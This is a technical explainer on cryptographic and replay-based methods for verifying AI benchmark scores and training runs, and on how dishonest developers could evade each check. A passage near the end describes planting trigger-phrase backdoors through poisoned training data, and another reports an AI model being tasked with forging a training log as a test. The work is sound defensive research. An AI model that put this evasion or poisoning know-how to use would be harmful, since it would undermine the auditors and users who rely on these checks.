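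An auditor may not need a proof of every answer. Couteau and colleagues study how an auditor with few resources can check a claimed average score with help from a developer it doesn't trust. In the simplest version, the auditor draws the questions and the developer returns a grade for each answer. The auditor checks that the grades average to the claimed score, then grades a few randomly chosen answers itself.

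Suppose the developer claims 71%, but the model gets only 610 of the auditor's 1,000 questions right. To support the claim, the developer has to falsify about 100 grades. Each random check has a 10% chance of finding one, so 30 checks will find at least one about 96% of the time. If the claim is only one point too high, reaching the same confidence takes around 300 checks.

Couteau and colleagues show that the number of answers the auditor has to grade grows in proportion to 1/g, where g is the size of the exaggeration it wants to detect. Without the developer's help, it would grow with 1/g². Ignoring constant factors, detecting a five-point exaggeration takes 20 graded answers instead of 400. They also prove that no protocol of this type can do fundamentally better. If the questions come from real-world data, such as recorded chatbot conversations, the auditor still has to collect about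 1/g² of them, however much the developer helps.

Couteau and colleagues assume the auditor can query the model. If the weights are secret, the developer could instead commit to all the model's answers and grades, and then prove only the ones the auditor picks. Proving thirty 500-token answers from GPT-2 would take DeepProve about 86 minutes, compared with 48 hours for the full set.

This works with a live auditor, who gives the developer only one chance. A published proof, in which a hash function picks the answers to check, would need many more checks because the developer could grind, generating new proofs until one passed. With a 4% chance per attempt, a false score would pass after about 25 attempts on average.

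### The best of 100 models

Committing to the weights first doesn't stop a developer from committing to many models and reporting the best one.

Suppose a developer trains 100 models with a true accuracy of 50%, meaning that each would answer half of all similar questions correctly, and tests them on the same 200 questions. Each model's score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The highest of the 100 scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above 50%, which is about 59%, or 118 correct answers. The developer publishes that model's hash with a proof that it answered 118 questions correctly. The proof is valid and the statement is true, but the model would still average 50% on new questions.

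The example assumes that the models make their mistakes independently. Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, so in practice the best score would usually be closer to the others. Using more questions also narrows the gap. With 2,000 questions, the best of the 100 models would score about 53%.

One remedy is a public log that nobody can edit. Before every evaluation, the developer enters the hash of the weights and the name of the benchmark, and it later publishes a result for every entry. A reader who sees 100 entries can then require a higher score. A single model with a true accuracy of 50% gets 113 or more of the 200 questions right less than 5% of the time, but for the best of 100 such models, that threshold rises to 124.

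The log can't show runs that the developer never entered. If the questions are public, the developer can test all 100 models privately and register only the winner. A proof can show that a computation took place, but it can't rule out others. Registration is much more reliable if the auditor reveals the questions only after the log closes. Every model that could win must then already be in the log, so readers can see how many there were.

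An auditor can also limit each developer to one entry per set of questions, or retest the winner on new questions. DeepProve would take under 10 hours to produce the second proof for GPT-2 with 200 new questions of 500 tokens each. The winner in the example would have less than a 1% chance of scoring 59% or more again.

### Test questions in the training data

VAIL, a company that promotes verifiable evaluations, says that changing the evaluation tool, the model, the questions or the answers would invalidate a proof of a score. A developer can make none of these changes and still report an inflated score if the model saw the questions during training.

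Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions in a 500-question benchmark without having seen the answers, but it memorised the answers to 100 of them from a website in its training data. It gets those 100 right and 40% of the other 400, which makes 260 correct answers, or 52%. A proof of that score would be valid, even though the score overstates how many of the questions the model can solve. South and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a developer could train a model to game a benchmark and then serve that same model to its customers.

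Benchmark questions can leak into training data by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where people discuss and copy the questions. Having the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions helps only if the questions are new. If the auditor picks 500 questions at random from a public set of 5,000, the developer can't train on those 500 in particular, but could already have trained on all 5,000.

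South and colleagues suggest that a regulator or company could keep a benchmark off the internet and publish only its hash. Readers could then confirm that two models were tested on the same questions without seeing the questions. But they would have to trust whoever wrote the questions, and South and colleagues note that a score on an unknown test is uninformative by itself. A developer that keeps its weights secret has to run the model itself, so it sees the questions during the evaluation and can train its next model on them. The auditor therefore needs new questions for each round.

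The other option is to prove which data went into training, which would show that the evaluation questions were not included. This requires a proof about the training run, which is much harder to produce than a proof of a score.

### Defective graders

A proof of grading shows that the grading program ran as written, including any mistakes in it. Developers have relied on such programs for years without noticing how often the programs were wrong.

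The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. The model writes a fix, and the grader runs tests on it. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in leading models' training data, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

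Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly would score about 84% if the flawed tests rejected its fixes for the 82. A model that had memorised the leaked original fixes could score higher, because the tests accept them. A developer could attach a valid proof to either score.

Developers can limit the damage by proving the answers separately from the grading. If the tests turn out to be faulty, the developer can run the corrected grader on the answers it has already committed to. The slow part, such as DeepProve's 48 hours, doesn't need repeating. A developer that proved everything in one circuit and discarded the answers would have to start again.

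Some benchmarks have no grading program because people judge the answers. This is common in tests of safety or cultural appropriateness, where two careful graders can disagree about the same answer. Couteau and colleagues calculate how much this weakens their audit protocol. If the developer's graders and the auditor's disagree completely on 3% of answers and agree on the rest, the protocol can detect only exaggerations of more than six points, twice the rate of disagreement. It can still detect a 10-point exaggeration, but the auditor must grade about six times as many answers as it would if the graders always agreed.

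## Proving a training run

A proof of training shows that committed weights came from running a declared procedure on committed data. It could help a developer show that benchmark questions stayed out of its model's training. The prover has to account for every step of the training run, which may have used thousands of graphics cards for weeks.

### What the relation has to fix

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact form of the relation. The public inputs are a commitment to the model M and one to the dataset D, and the witness contains M and D. The relation holds if both match their commitments and M = Train(D), where Train is a public algorithm.

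For a neural network, Train needs more inputs than the data. The statement must fix the starting weights, because otherwise the trainer could start from a competitor's finished model, run one step that barely changes it, and prove that "training" produced the result. It must also fix the number of steps, the learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights), and the random seed that determines the order of the data. A trainer who can choose the seed can train a hundred models and prove only the best one. An auditor can make this harder by choosing the seed after the trainer has committed to the data and the program.

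The arithmetic must also be reproducible. Melissaris and colleagues point out that floating-point results can vary with the hardware, the compiler and the rounding mode, so the verifier has no single correct run to check against. Most systems avoid this by training in fixed-point arithmetic, which still rounds but gives the same result on every machine.

### One training step

Training repeats the same short cycle many times. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight, w₁ = 3, and then by another, w₂ = 1, and is trained with a learning rate of 0.01.

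| Part of the step | What the proof has to show |
|---|---|
| Batch selection | The seed picks example 417,203, and the committed dataset has input 2 and target 10 at that position |
| Forward pass | 3 × 2 = 6, then 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Loss | The error is 6 − 10 = −4, so the loss is ½ × (−4)² = 8 |
| Backward pass | The gradient is −4 × 6 = −24 for w₂ and −4 × 1 × 2 = −8 for w₁ |
| Optimizer update | w₂ = 1 + 0.01 × 24 = 1.24 and w₁ = 3 + 0.01 × 8 = 3.08 |

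The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, so the update moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With the new weights, the network outputs about 7.64, which is closer to 10.

In a real network the weights are matrices, and each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient passed to the previous layer. Batch selection takes little work by comparison. If the dataset is a Merkle tree with a million examples, the prover opens each example with about 20 hashes.

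Proving a training step also means proving the weight update, which isn't part of a proof of a model's output. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses a division and a square root to update it. A model with a billion weights therefore carries three billion numbers from one step to the next. A proof of a finished model's output can reuse an earlier commitment to the weights, but in training the weights change at every step. At FlashProve's 39 minutes per commitment, committing to the new weights after each of 100,000 steps would take more than seven years of computing, not counting the time to prove the arithmetic.

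### Joining the steps

Each step's proof contains a commitment to the weights and running averages before the step and another to those after it. The steps form one run if each starts with the commitment that the previous one ended with. Recursion, in which one proof shows that another is valid, saves the verifier from checking every step's proof and comparing the commitments. The proof for step 2 also shows that the proof for step 1 is valid, the proof for step 3 does the same for step 2, and so on, so the last proof covers the whole run. Each proof has to pass on the step number, the starting weights' hash and the dataset commitment. Without the step number, a trainer could stop after ten steps and claim to have run a thousand.

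A trainer that saves the weights after every step can instead have many machines prove different steps at once and merge the proofs in pairs. Saving the weights this often takes a lot of storage for a large model. The weights of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1 405B, take up about 810 GB, so saving them after each of 100,000 steps would take about 81 petabytes.

### From logistic regression to VGG-11

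Researchers began with very simple models. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) proved the training of a logistic regression model, which combines the inputs with a single set of weights to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The prover took close to an hour for the data-dependent preparation and under 10 minutes for the online phase that followed. The verifier took a few seconds for the preparation and less than half a minute for the online phase.

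In 2023, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) announced zkDL, a proof system for neural networks. Its developers reported that, for a 16-layer network with 200 million parameters, each training step took less than a minute to prove and produced less than 20 kB of proof. Proving a thousand such steps would take under 17 hours but leave up to 20 MB of separate proofs to check. A 2026 review describes zkDL as handling tens of millions of parameters, so the 200 million figure deserves some caution.

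*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which joins the training steps into one proof through incrementally verifiable computation, the chained form of recursion described above. Proving takes about 15 minutes per iteration for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 11 layers of weights. At that rate, proving 1,000 iterations would take a little over ten days.

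Training usually takes far more than 1,000 iterations. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, estimate that a step-by-step proof for VGG-11 over 150 epochs, or passes through the data, would take 118,671 hours, about 13.5 years. This is consistent with 15 minutes per iteration, which gives about 475,000 iterations, roughly the number needed for 150 epochs of 50,000 images in batches of 16.

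### Why language models are out of reach

VGG-11 is tiny compared with current language models. Even if proofs of training became as efficient as the best proofs of model outputs, they would cost too much. With FlashProve's overhead of at least 72 times, proving a $100 million training run would cost more than $7 billion.

Integer arithmetic is also a problem for training. A provider can convert a finished model to integers, but a trainer would have to do the whole run in integers or prove a different run from the one that produced the model. Small rounding differences matter more in training because each step starts from the rounded results of the last.

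Researchers have therefore looked for ways to do less work. Some of these keep the statement the same, but most prove something weaker.

### Checking the finished model

For some models, a verifier can check the final weights without checking the training process, because the right answer is easy to recognise. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes how to prove that the final weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data.

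When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), a prover can show that the trained weights are close to the optimum by proving that the gradient, which is zero at the optimum, is small. If the loss includes a common penalty on large weights, λ/2 times the sum of their squares, then the distance to the optimum is at most the size of the gradient divided by λ. For example, if λ is 0.1 and the gradient has size 0.001, the weights are within 0.01 of the optimum. The prover computes the gradient once over the whole dataset, so the size of the statement to be proved doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

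The proof no longer shows which algorithm the trainer ran, but this hardly matters for a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, because any honest method ends near the same point. For the same reason, the trainer can't pick a favourable seed. The loss of a neural network isn't convex and has many low points, and a model that someone has tampered with can be at one of them.

For neural networks, the 2026 paper by Tan and colleagues proposes a weaker check called directional sharpness. It makes a short series of small random changes to the weights and measures how much the training loss rises after each. Models whose loss stays low tend to do better on new data. Proving this measurement for VGG-11 took 88.87 minutes, about 1/80,000 of the estimated time for proving every training step. The proof doesn't show whether the trainer followed the declared procedure, and the evidence linking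 the measurement to performance on new data is largely experimental. *zkLLMPoT*, which proves a model's score on an auditor's texts, also leaves the training procedure out of what it proves.

### Checking a decision tree without growing it again

ZKBoost proves the full statement without repeating the run. It covers XGBoost, a widely used method for data in tables, such as credit records. XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. At every branch it tries the possible splits of the data, such as "income below 40,000", and keeps the one with the highest gain, a measure of how much the split improves the predictions.

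Melissaris and colleagues check the finished trees rather than growing them again inside a proof. Regrowing them would be slow, because the prover would have to sort the data down each branch without revealing where each record went. Their method works out which leaf each record reaches, adds up the records' contributions from the leaves to the root, and confirms that every split has the highest gain and every leaf has the right value. Since all the trees already exist, the prover can check them in parallel. Melissaris and colleagues prove that their check accepts a model exactly when the training algorithm would have produced it.

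Checking is still a lot of work. With 54 features divided into 128 ranges each, a branch has about 6,900 possible splits. A hundred trees of depth 5 have 3,100 branches, so the proof covers over 21 million candidates. A cheating prover could also exploit wrap-around in the finite field to make a worse split look like the best, so the protocol includes range checks.

On a single processor thread and a fast network, proving the training of 100 trees took 19 minutes for a breast cancer dataset of 569 records and 53 minutes for a much larger set of forestry data. A slower connection raised the times to 32 and 93 minutes. The parties exchanged 52 GB of messages for the smaller dataset and 154 GB for the larger. The protocol is also interactive, so the trainer can't publish the proof for others to check.

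The proof covers a fixed-point version of XGBoost, whose accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the original's in every test. Neural networks have no comparable shortcut, because nobody can confirm from the final weights alone that a particular series of steps led to them.

### Proving only the fine-tuning

Developers often adapt an existing language model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 addition has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the number in the full matrix. The prover has far fewer weights to update and commit to at each step, although the forward and backward passes still go through the whole model.

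VeriLoRA, presented at a 2026 security conference, proves one LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds on an A100 graphics card. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for texts of 2,048 tokens, and use recursion to merge the steps into a final proof of 4 to 6 MB. At those speeds, 1,000 steps would take five to nine hours. But the paper's abstract doesn't give the size of the model, and its introduction includes a paragraph on Wi-Fi sensing, which has little to do with fine-tuning language models, so these figures need an independent test before anyone relies on them.

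A proof of fine-tuning that starts from a public model does not cover that model's original training, so it would still verify if that training had included the benchmark questions.

### Sampling a frontier training run

The most ambitious proposal concerns the largest models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) suggests proving only randomly chosen parts of a run. Before training starts, the trainer publishes hashes of the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. During the run, the trainer's graphics cards hash six intermediate results per layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain, while a device that the auditor installs on the network hashes the traffic between machines. Once the chain is final, the auditor reveals a secret seed that selects steps, layers and individual numbers.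 The trainer recomputes those steps and proves in a zkVM that the selected numbers are correct.

The zkVM checks the floating-point arithmetic that the hardware performed, including its rounding, which rules out the fast matrix checks. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 at each step. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Freivalds' check compares two calculations that add the same numbers in different orders, so rounding differences would make it reject correct results from a graphics card.

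Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead recompute individual entries of each matrix product with a special circuit, which splits every number into its sign, exponent and digits. The circuit needs about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, where constraints are the equations that a proof system checks. To limit the work, the auditor picks 4,605 random entries per product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10²⁰. But if a trainer changed a single entry in a 2,048 by 16,384 result, the auditor would miss it 99.99% of the time.

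The graphics cards must also add numbers in the same order every time, or the trainer can't reproduce its own results. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, enforcing a fixed order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. Most of the other overhead figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the trainer's total overhead at 2% to 10% for a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B.

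The paper also estimates that proving one full step of such a run, with sampled entries, would take 1,024 graphics cards about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would therefore cost $1.4 billion, compared with about $100 million for the training. Checking every entry instead of a sample would take the same cards over 170 years per step.

The audit that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest costs about $326,000 and consists mostly of small checks on single operations, plus ten full steps. Its security depends heavily on the kind of cheating the auditor wants to catch. If 1% of the steps were false, checking 1,000 random steps would almost certainly include one, but 1,000 full-step proofs would cost $14 million. Ten full steps would miss the cheating 90% of the time, so the cheaper audit relies on its small checks to catch a falsified operation. If the trainer altered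 just one step in 100,000, even 1,000 sampled steps would include it only 1% of the time. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the method as good for detection only.

A narrower claim, such as how much computing a training run used, needs fewer checks. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra rules on general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer might avoid these rules by secretly training on extra data and declaring less computing than it used. If it used ten times the declared data, 90% of the examples in its batches would be missing from the committed dataset, and two random checks would expose it with 99% probability. Seven checks would do the same for a developer that used twice the declared data. Auditing this claim alone might cost $15,000 to $25,000.

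Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has yet done, even for a language model with a million parameters. If this proves impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which many leading developers now use, so 36 months is best read as a target for simpler training than most companies do today.

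### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of training takes the committed data as given. Tan and colleagues assume in their 2026 paper that someone has authenticated the dataset, and note that earlier proofs of training rely on the same assumption. A trainer who commits to stolen customer records, or to text full of errors, can still produce a valid proof.

Proving where the data came from requires separate evidence for each earlier stage. Some cameras sign their photographs, but cropping or resizing one breaks the signature, and the verifier then has to trust the editing software. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, found no full method for verifying the stage where developers filter and convert raw data into a training set. They also knew of no project that had joined proofs for every stage, from raw data to the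 finished model's replies. Allen and colleagues explain that, for data from the web, a system can show that a weather report came from a particular site but not that the report is accurate.

The trainer can also prove that the data exclude certain content. For the benchmark questions, the trainer can run a program that searches the committed dataset for exact copies and prove that it found none. Such a proof covers only what the program searches for, so this one would miss a translated or paraphrased question, a worked solution that never quotes the question, or text by another model that gives the answers in a new form.

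The proof also doesn't show how many runs the trainer made, so a developer can still train many models and report only the best. The network device in the frontier proposal counts steps on the machines it monitors, so it would reveal extra steps there. It would not reveal a second run in a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about.

Finally, a model can behave badly even if its training was carried out perfectly. If someone plants examples in the data that pair a certain phrase with wrong answers, honest training will teach the model to answer wrongly whenever the phrase appears. The model can still score well on ordinary tests, which rarely contain the phrase. In their 2026 experiments, Tan and colleagues found that directional sharpness flagged models with hidden triggers of this kind even when test accuracy didn't. But this warning sign is based on experiments with particular models,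 and a trainer who knows the measure may find a way around it.

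## Replaying samples, settling disputes and relying on hardware

Cryptographically proving a large training run takes too much computing to be practical today, and proving a model's replies takes dozens of times as much computing as producing them. Other checks for both need less computing, but each requires the verifier to place trust that a proof does not require, such as trust in an auditor, a second provider, a hidden program or a chip manufacturer.

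### Replaying parts of a training run

Replay means running part of a recorded computation again and comparing the results. In a training run, the trainer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. The verifier picks a few segments between checkpoints, repeats the training steps from the start of each, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

A 2021 protocol called proof-of-learning used replay to settle who had trained a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, describe how it worked and how other researchers broke it. The real trainer has a series of checkpoints that leads to the final weights. A thief who copied only the final weights has none, and the protocol aimed to make forging a series as much work as the original training. The comparison had to allow small differences, because two runs on graphics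 cards (GPUs) rarely give identical numbers. Attackers found several ways to forge a series cheaply:

- They could invent checkpoints leading to the stolen weights, then construct artificial training data whose updates move the model from each checkpoint to the next.
- They could pick "random" starting weights that already lay close to the stolen ones, because the statistical tests for randomness were too loose to notice.
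- They could falsify only a modest share of the checkpoints and count on the verifier being unable to afford to rerun them all.

Choi and colleagues addressed these attacks in 2023 with a protocol that requires the trainer to compute the random seed from the dataset. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Editing the data to steer the weights therefore changes the starting weights and the order too, so the edit no longer has its intended effect.

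They also added a test that takes little enough computing to run on every segment. A model fits text it has just trained on unusually well, and the effect fades over the following checkpoints. For each passage, the verifier measures how much the model's loss improved between two checkpoints and compares this with the improvement on texts outside the training data. Of the outside texts, 10% fall in the lowest tenth of these improvements, while passages the model really trained on seldom do. If 4% of the passages in a segment fall that low, the trainer can have skipped at most about 40% of the segment, since skipping 40% would by itself put about 4% of the passages there. The verifier then reruns only the segments that look suspicious. The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computing used for training.

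The verifier has to see the training data, the code and the weights, and the trainer has to trust it to keep them secret. Choi and colleagues also say that their tests are not provably robust. Their evidence for the tests is that they catch the published attacks. The design also has a weakness, because a developer who trained on all the declared data plus the answers to a benchmark would still show the expected pattern for the declared data.

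### The chance that false steps escape

Suppose that k steps of a run are false, and that the verifier replays each step with probability p, choosing at random after the trainer has committed to the results. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, the results are:

| False steps | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
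| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Replaying samples of a training run, like proving samples of it, catches a trainer who cheats throughout but usually misses one who needs only a few false steps. To have only a 5% chance of missing a single false step, the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run.

### A signed log of every training step

Replay by an outsider has two practical problems. The trainer has to store many large checkpoints, and the verifier needs hardware that can run the training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid both by replaying random steps on the trainer's own machine, during the run, and keeping a log that anyone can check afterwards. A small program that comes with their software, called the attestor here, controls the log. Each training step goes as follows:

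1. The software records short fingerprints of the weights and of the optimizer's running averages, and a hash of the batch of data.
2. The trainer's machine performs the update, and the software records fingerprints of the result.
3. The attestor hashes the log so far to get a random-looking number, which selects about 1% of steps for replay.
4. If the step is selected, the software restores the old state and runs the declared update again. It compares the weight fingerprint, all the running averages and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
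5. The attestor signs the record and adds it to the log, together with a hash of the previous record.

The order matters because the trainer commits to the result of a step before learning whether it will be replayed. The attestor also uses a one-way function to replace its signing key after every record, so someone who stole the current key could not use it to rewrite earlier records.

An ordinary hash of the weights would be slow to compute at every step, and it would fail whenever someone checked the final model on a machine that rounds differently. Liu and Sharma instead use a sketch, which multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow random matrix. For example, if a row has four weights and the narrow matrix is a single column of halves, the sketch of the row is half the sum of its weights. Changing one weight changes the sketch, so a cheater has to alter another weight to cancel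 the change. With ten random columns, a change that leaves the sketch of a row intact must alter at least eleven weights in that row. The more weights a cheater alters, the more likely the random spot check is to hit one of them.

The verifier checks the signatures and confirms that each step starts from the state where the previous one ended and that a replay took place wherever the random numbers required one. It then computes the sketch of the final model and looks for it in the log. It can do all this on one processor core without training anything, and the memory it needs doesn't grow with the length of the log.

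Readers can also use the log to check whether a benchmark question was in the training data, which a proof of the benchmark score does not show. The log contains a hash of every fixed-length run of consecutive tokens in that data, so a reader can hash the question and look for a match without seeing the rest of the data. This check would miss a paraphrase of the question.

#### Cost and detection

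For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, the log increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In a short test on a smaller model, the training loss was identical with and without the log.

Liu and Sharma then replaced, added and removed training data, and replayed 1% of the training steps. They detected almost every change at least as large as those in published data-poisoning attacks, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. The detection rates were close to those their formula predicted. For comparison, they also ran the test from Choi and colleagues, which did not reliably detect added data.

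In these experiments the false data were spread evenly over the run, but the formula implies that a cheater would be caught less often if the data were concentrated in a few steps. Ten extra steps full of planted examples would go undetected 90% of the time. Whether ten steps are enough to change a model's behaviour depends on the attack.

The formula also assumes that replaying a false step always exposes it. This holds when the step changes the sketch or the optimizer's running averages, as training on different data almost always would. But Liu and Sharma's proof also has to cover a cheater who changes only the weights, in a pattern the sketch misses. A replay then exposes the cheater only if the single spot-checked weight is among the altered ones, so the proven bound is far weaker than (1 − p)^k. When they tried to construct such a change by training a 100-million-parameter model against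 the published sketch, the sketch detected every attempt that meaningfully changed the model's output.

#### Trusting the attestor

The log is trustworthy only if the attestor is, and the attestor holds the signing key while running on a computer that the trainer controls. A trainer who extracted the key, or made the attestor skip the replays, could sign a false log. Liu and Sharma protect the attestor with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program to make its secrets hard for the person running it to find. They call this protection an engineering assumption. The attestor also calls some Python code that shares an environment with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection of that Python code as best-effort.

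No professional security team has audited the software. Liu and Sharma gave it to Kimi K3, an AI model, and asked it to work out the method and forge a log, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence that the software would withstand a company with skilled engineers and months to work on it. A zkVM could replace the obfuscated program and remove the need to assume that the obfuscation holds, but the timings above are for the obfuscated version.

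The verifier must also have the starting weights, because the method gives no guarantee about information the trainer hid in them beforehand. It must issue a single-use number for each run and count an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a trainer with 300 false steps could keep restarting and would pass after about 20 attempts on average.

### Settling a dispute between two providers

Refereed delegation replaces trust in one provider with a weaker assumption about several. The client gives the same computation to two or more providers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed the method for ordinary computer programs. It relies on the fact that two parties who start from the same state and end with different results must have diverged at some step.

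Suppose two providers each train a model for a million steps from the same starting weights, and report different final weights. The referee proceeds like this:

1. It asks both providers for a hash of their state after step 500,000.
2. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half. If they differ, it began in the first half.
3. It asks for the hashes at the middle of the remaining half, and continues in the same way. After 20 rounds a single step remains, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.
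4. The providers agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it. The referee obtains the earlier state, checks it against the agreed hash, runs the step itself and rejects any provider whose hash doesn't match.

The referee has run one step instead of a million. If at least one provider is honest, the client gets the correct result, whereas a majority vote needs most providers to be honest. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde* that when no provider is honest, a shared wrong result never triggers a dispute, and if the wrong results all differ, the referee still accepts one of them.

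An optimistic scheme can avoid a second full run. The client accepts the result by default, and someone reruns the computation only if they suspect cheating. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses this arrangement. An auditor who suspects cheating repeats the training run. If the results differ, a search for where the runs diverge produces evidence that a judge can check by rerunning a small part of the training. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit. The guarantee depends on an honest auditor checking.

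#### Narrowing the dispute to one operation

Even one training step of a large model may be too much for a referee, because the state takes up many gigabytes and the step needs still more memory. Arun and colleagues therefore continue the search inside the step. Both providers list every operation in order, such as a matrix product or a weight update, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee then finds the first operation where the lists differ.

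If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the model's public description. If they disagree about an input, it checks which version matches the data they agreed on earlier. It has to recompute something only if they disagree about an output, and then it runs a single operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

Arun and colleagues also drop the halving. Hashes are short enough for each provider to send a hundred at once, so three rounds are enough for a million steps. The providers save 100 checkpoints during training and rerun only the disputed segment, which adds about 1% to the computation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, these checkpoints need a few terabytes of storage. With 20 checkpoints per round, storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes and the added computation rises to almost 6%.

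Verde comes mostly from researchers at Gensyn, a company building a network that rents out computing power from many owners who don't trust each other. Refereed delegation suits such a market, but it suits a developer with a secret model less well because a second provider needs the weights and the data.

### Why honest GPUs disagree

The search compares hashes, and a hash changes completely if a single bit of the state changes. This causes trouble because honest providers often produce different bits.

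Rounding can make a floating-point sum depend on the order of the additions, as in the earlier example of adding 1,000, 4 and 4. A GPU adds up a matrix product using thousands of threads at once. GPUs with different numbers of cores divide the work differently, and differences in memory size and speed can change which threads finish first. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, the same random seed and every available reproducibility setting turned on, but the weights still drifted apart. A referee comparing such runs would find a mismatch near the first step and could reject an honest provider.

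#### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer compute with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's results to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs affect only the last few digits of a 64-bit number, so rounding usually removes them. For example, if two GPUs get 0.73149998 and 0.73150003, rounding to four decimal places gives 0.7315 for both. But rounding fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 0.73154999 rounds to 0.7315 and 0.73155001 rounds to 0.7316.

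The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in the close cases, and the auditor copies those choices. With this log, the weights matched exactly across all three GPU types when training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

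Storage is the main limitation. Each GPT-2 step produced about 18 MB of compressed rounding records, which would come to 18 terabytes over a million steps. Proof-of-learning would need to save the weights at every step, which takes more than 140 times as much storage. The auditor needed very few of the rounding records, correcting only about 20 to 25 values per step at 32-bit precision.

A dishonest trainer who knows which GPU the auditor has could choose the rounding in close cases. This would let the trainer pick among slightly different models, all trained on the declared data with the declared settings. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPU differences change a model much less than shuffling the data does, so this is a small risk for a client who would accept any random order of the data.

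#### Fixing the order of additions

Arun and colleagues use RepOps, a library that removes the cause of the problem by performing additions in the same order on every GPU. In a matrix product, the GPU can still compute different entries at the same time, but it adds up the terms of each entry in a fixed order.

RepOps prevents the GPU from using its fastest methods. Training a model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, and 374% longer on a smaller T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took more than twice as long. RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and a single GPU on each side, while developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, often with 16-bit numbers.

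### Accepting small differences

The alternative is to decide how much results from honest GPUs can differ and reject only larger differences. This lets a provider use ordinary software at nearly full speed, but a cheater can make any change within the limit.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies such limits to model outputs, setting two for each operation. The worst-case limit is the largest rounding error that the floating-point standard allows. An honest provider never exceeds it, but it is very loose. The measured limit comes from running the model on four types of GPU and recording how far their results differ, and it is 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models. When someone challenges a result, the dispute narrows to one operation, as in Verde. It is then settled either by checking the operation against the worst-case limit or by having a committee recompute it and vote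 on whether the result lies within the measured limit.

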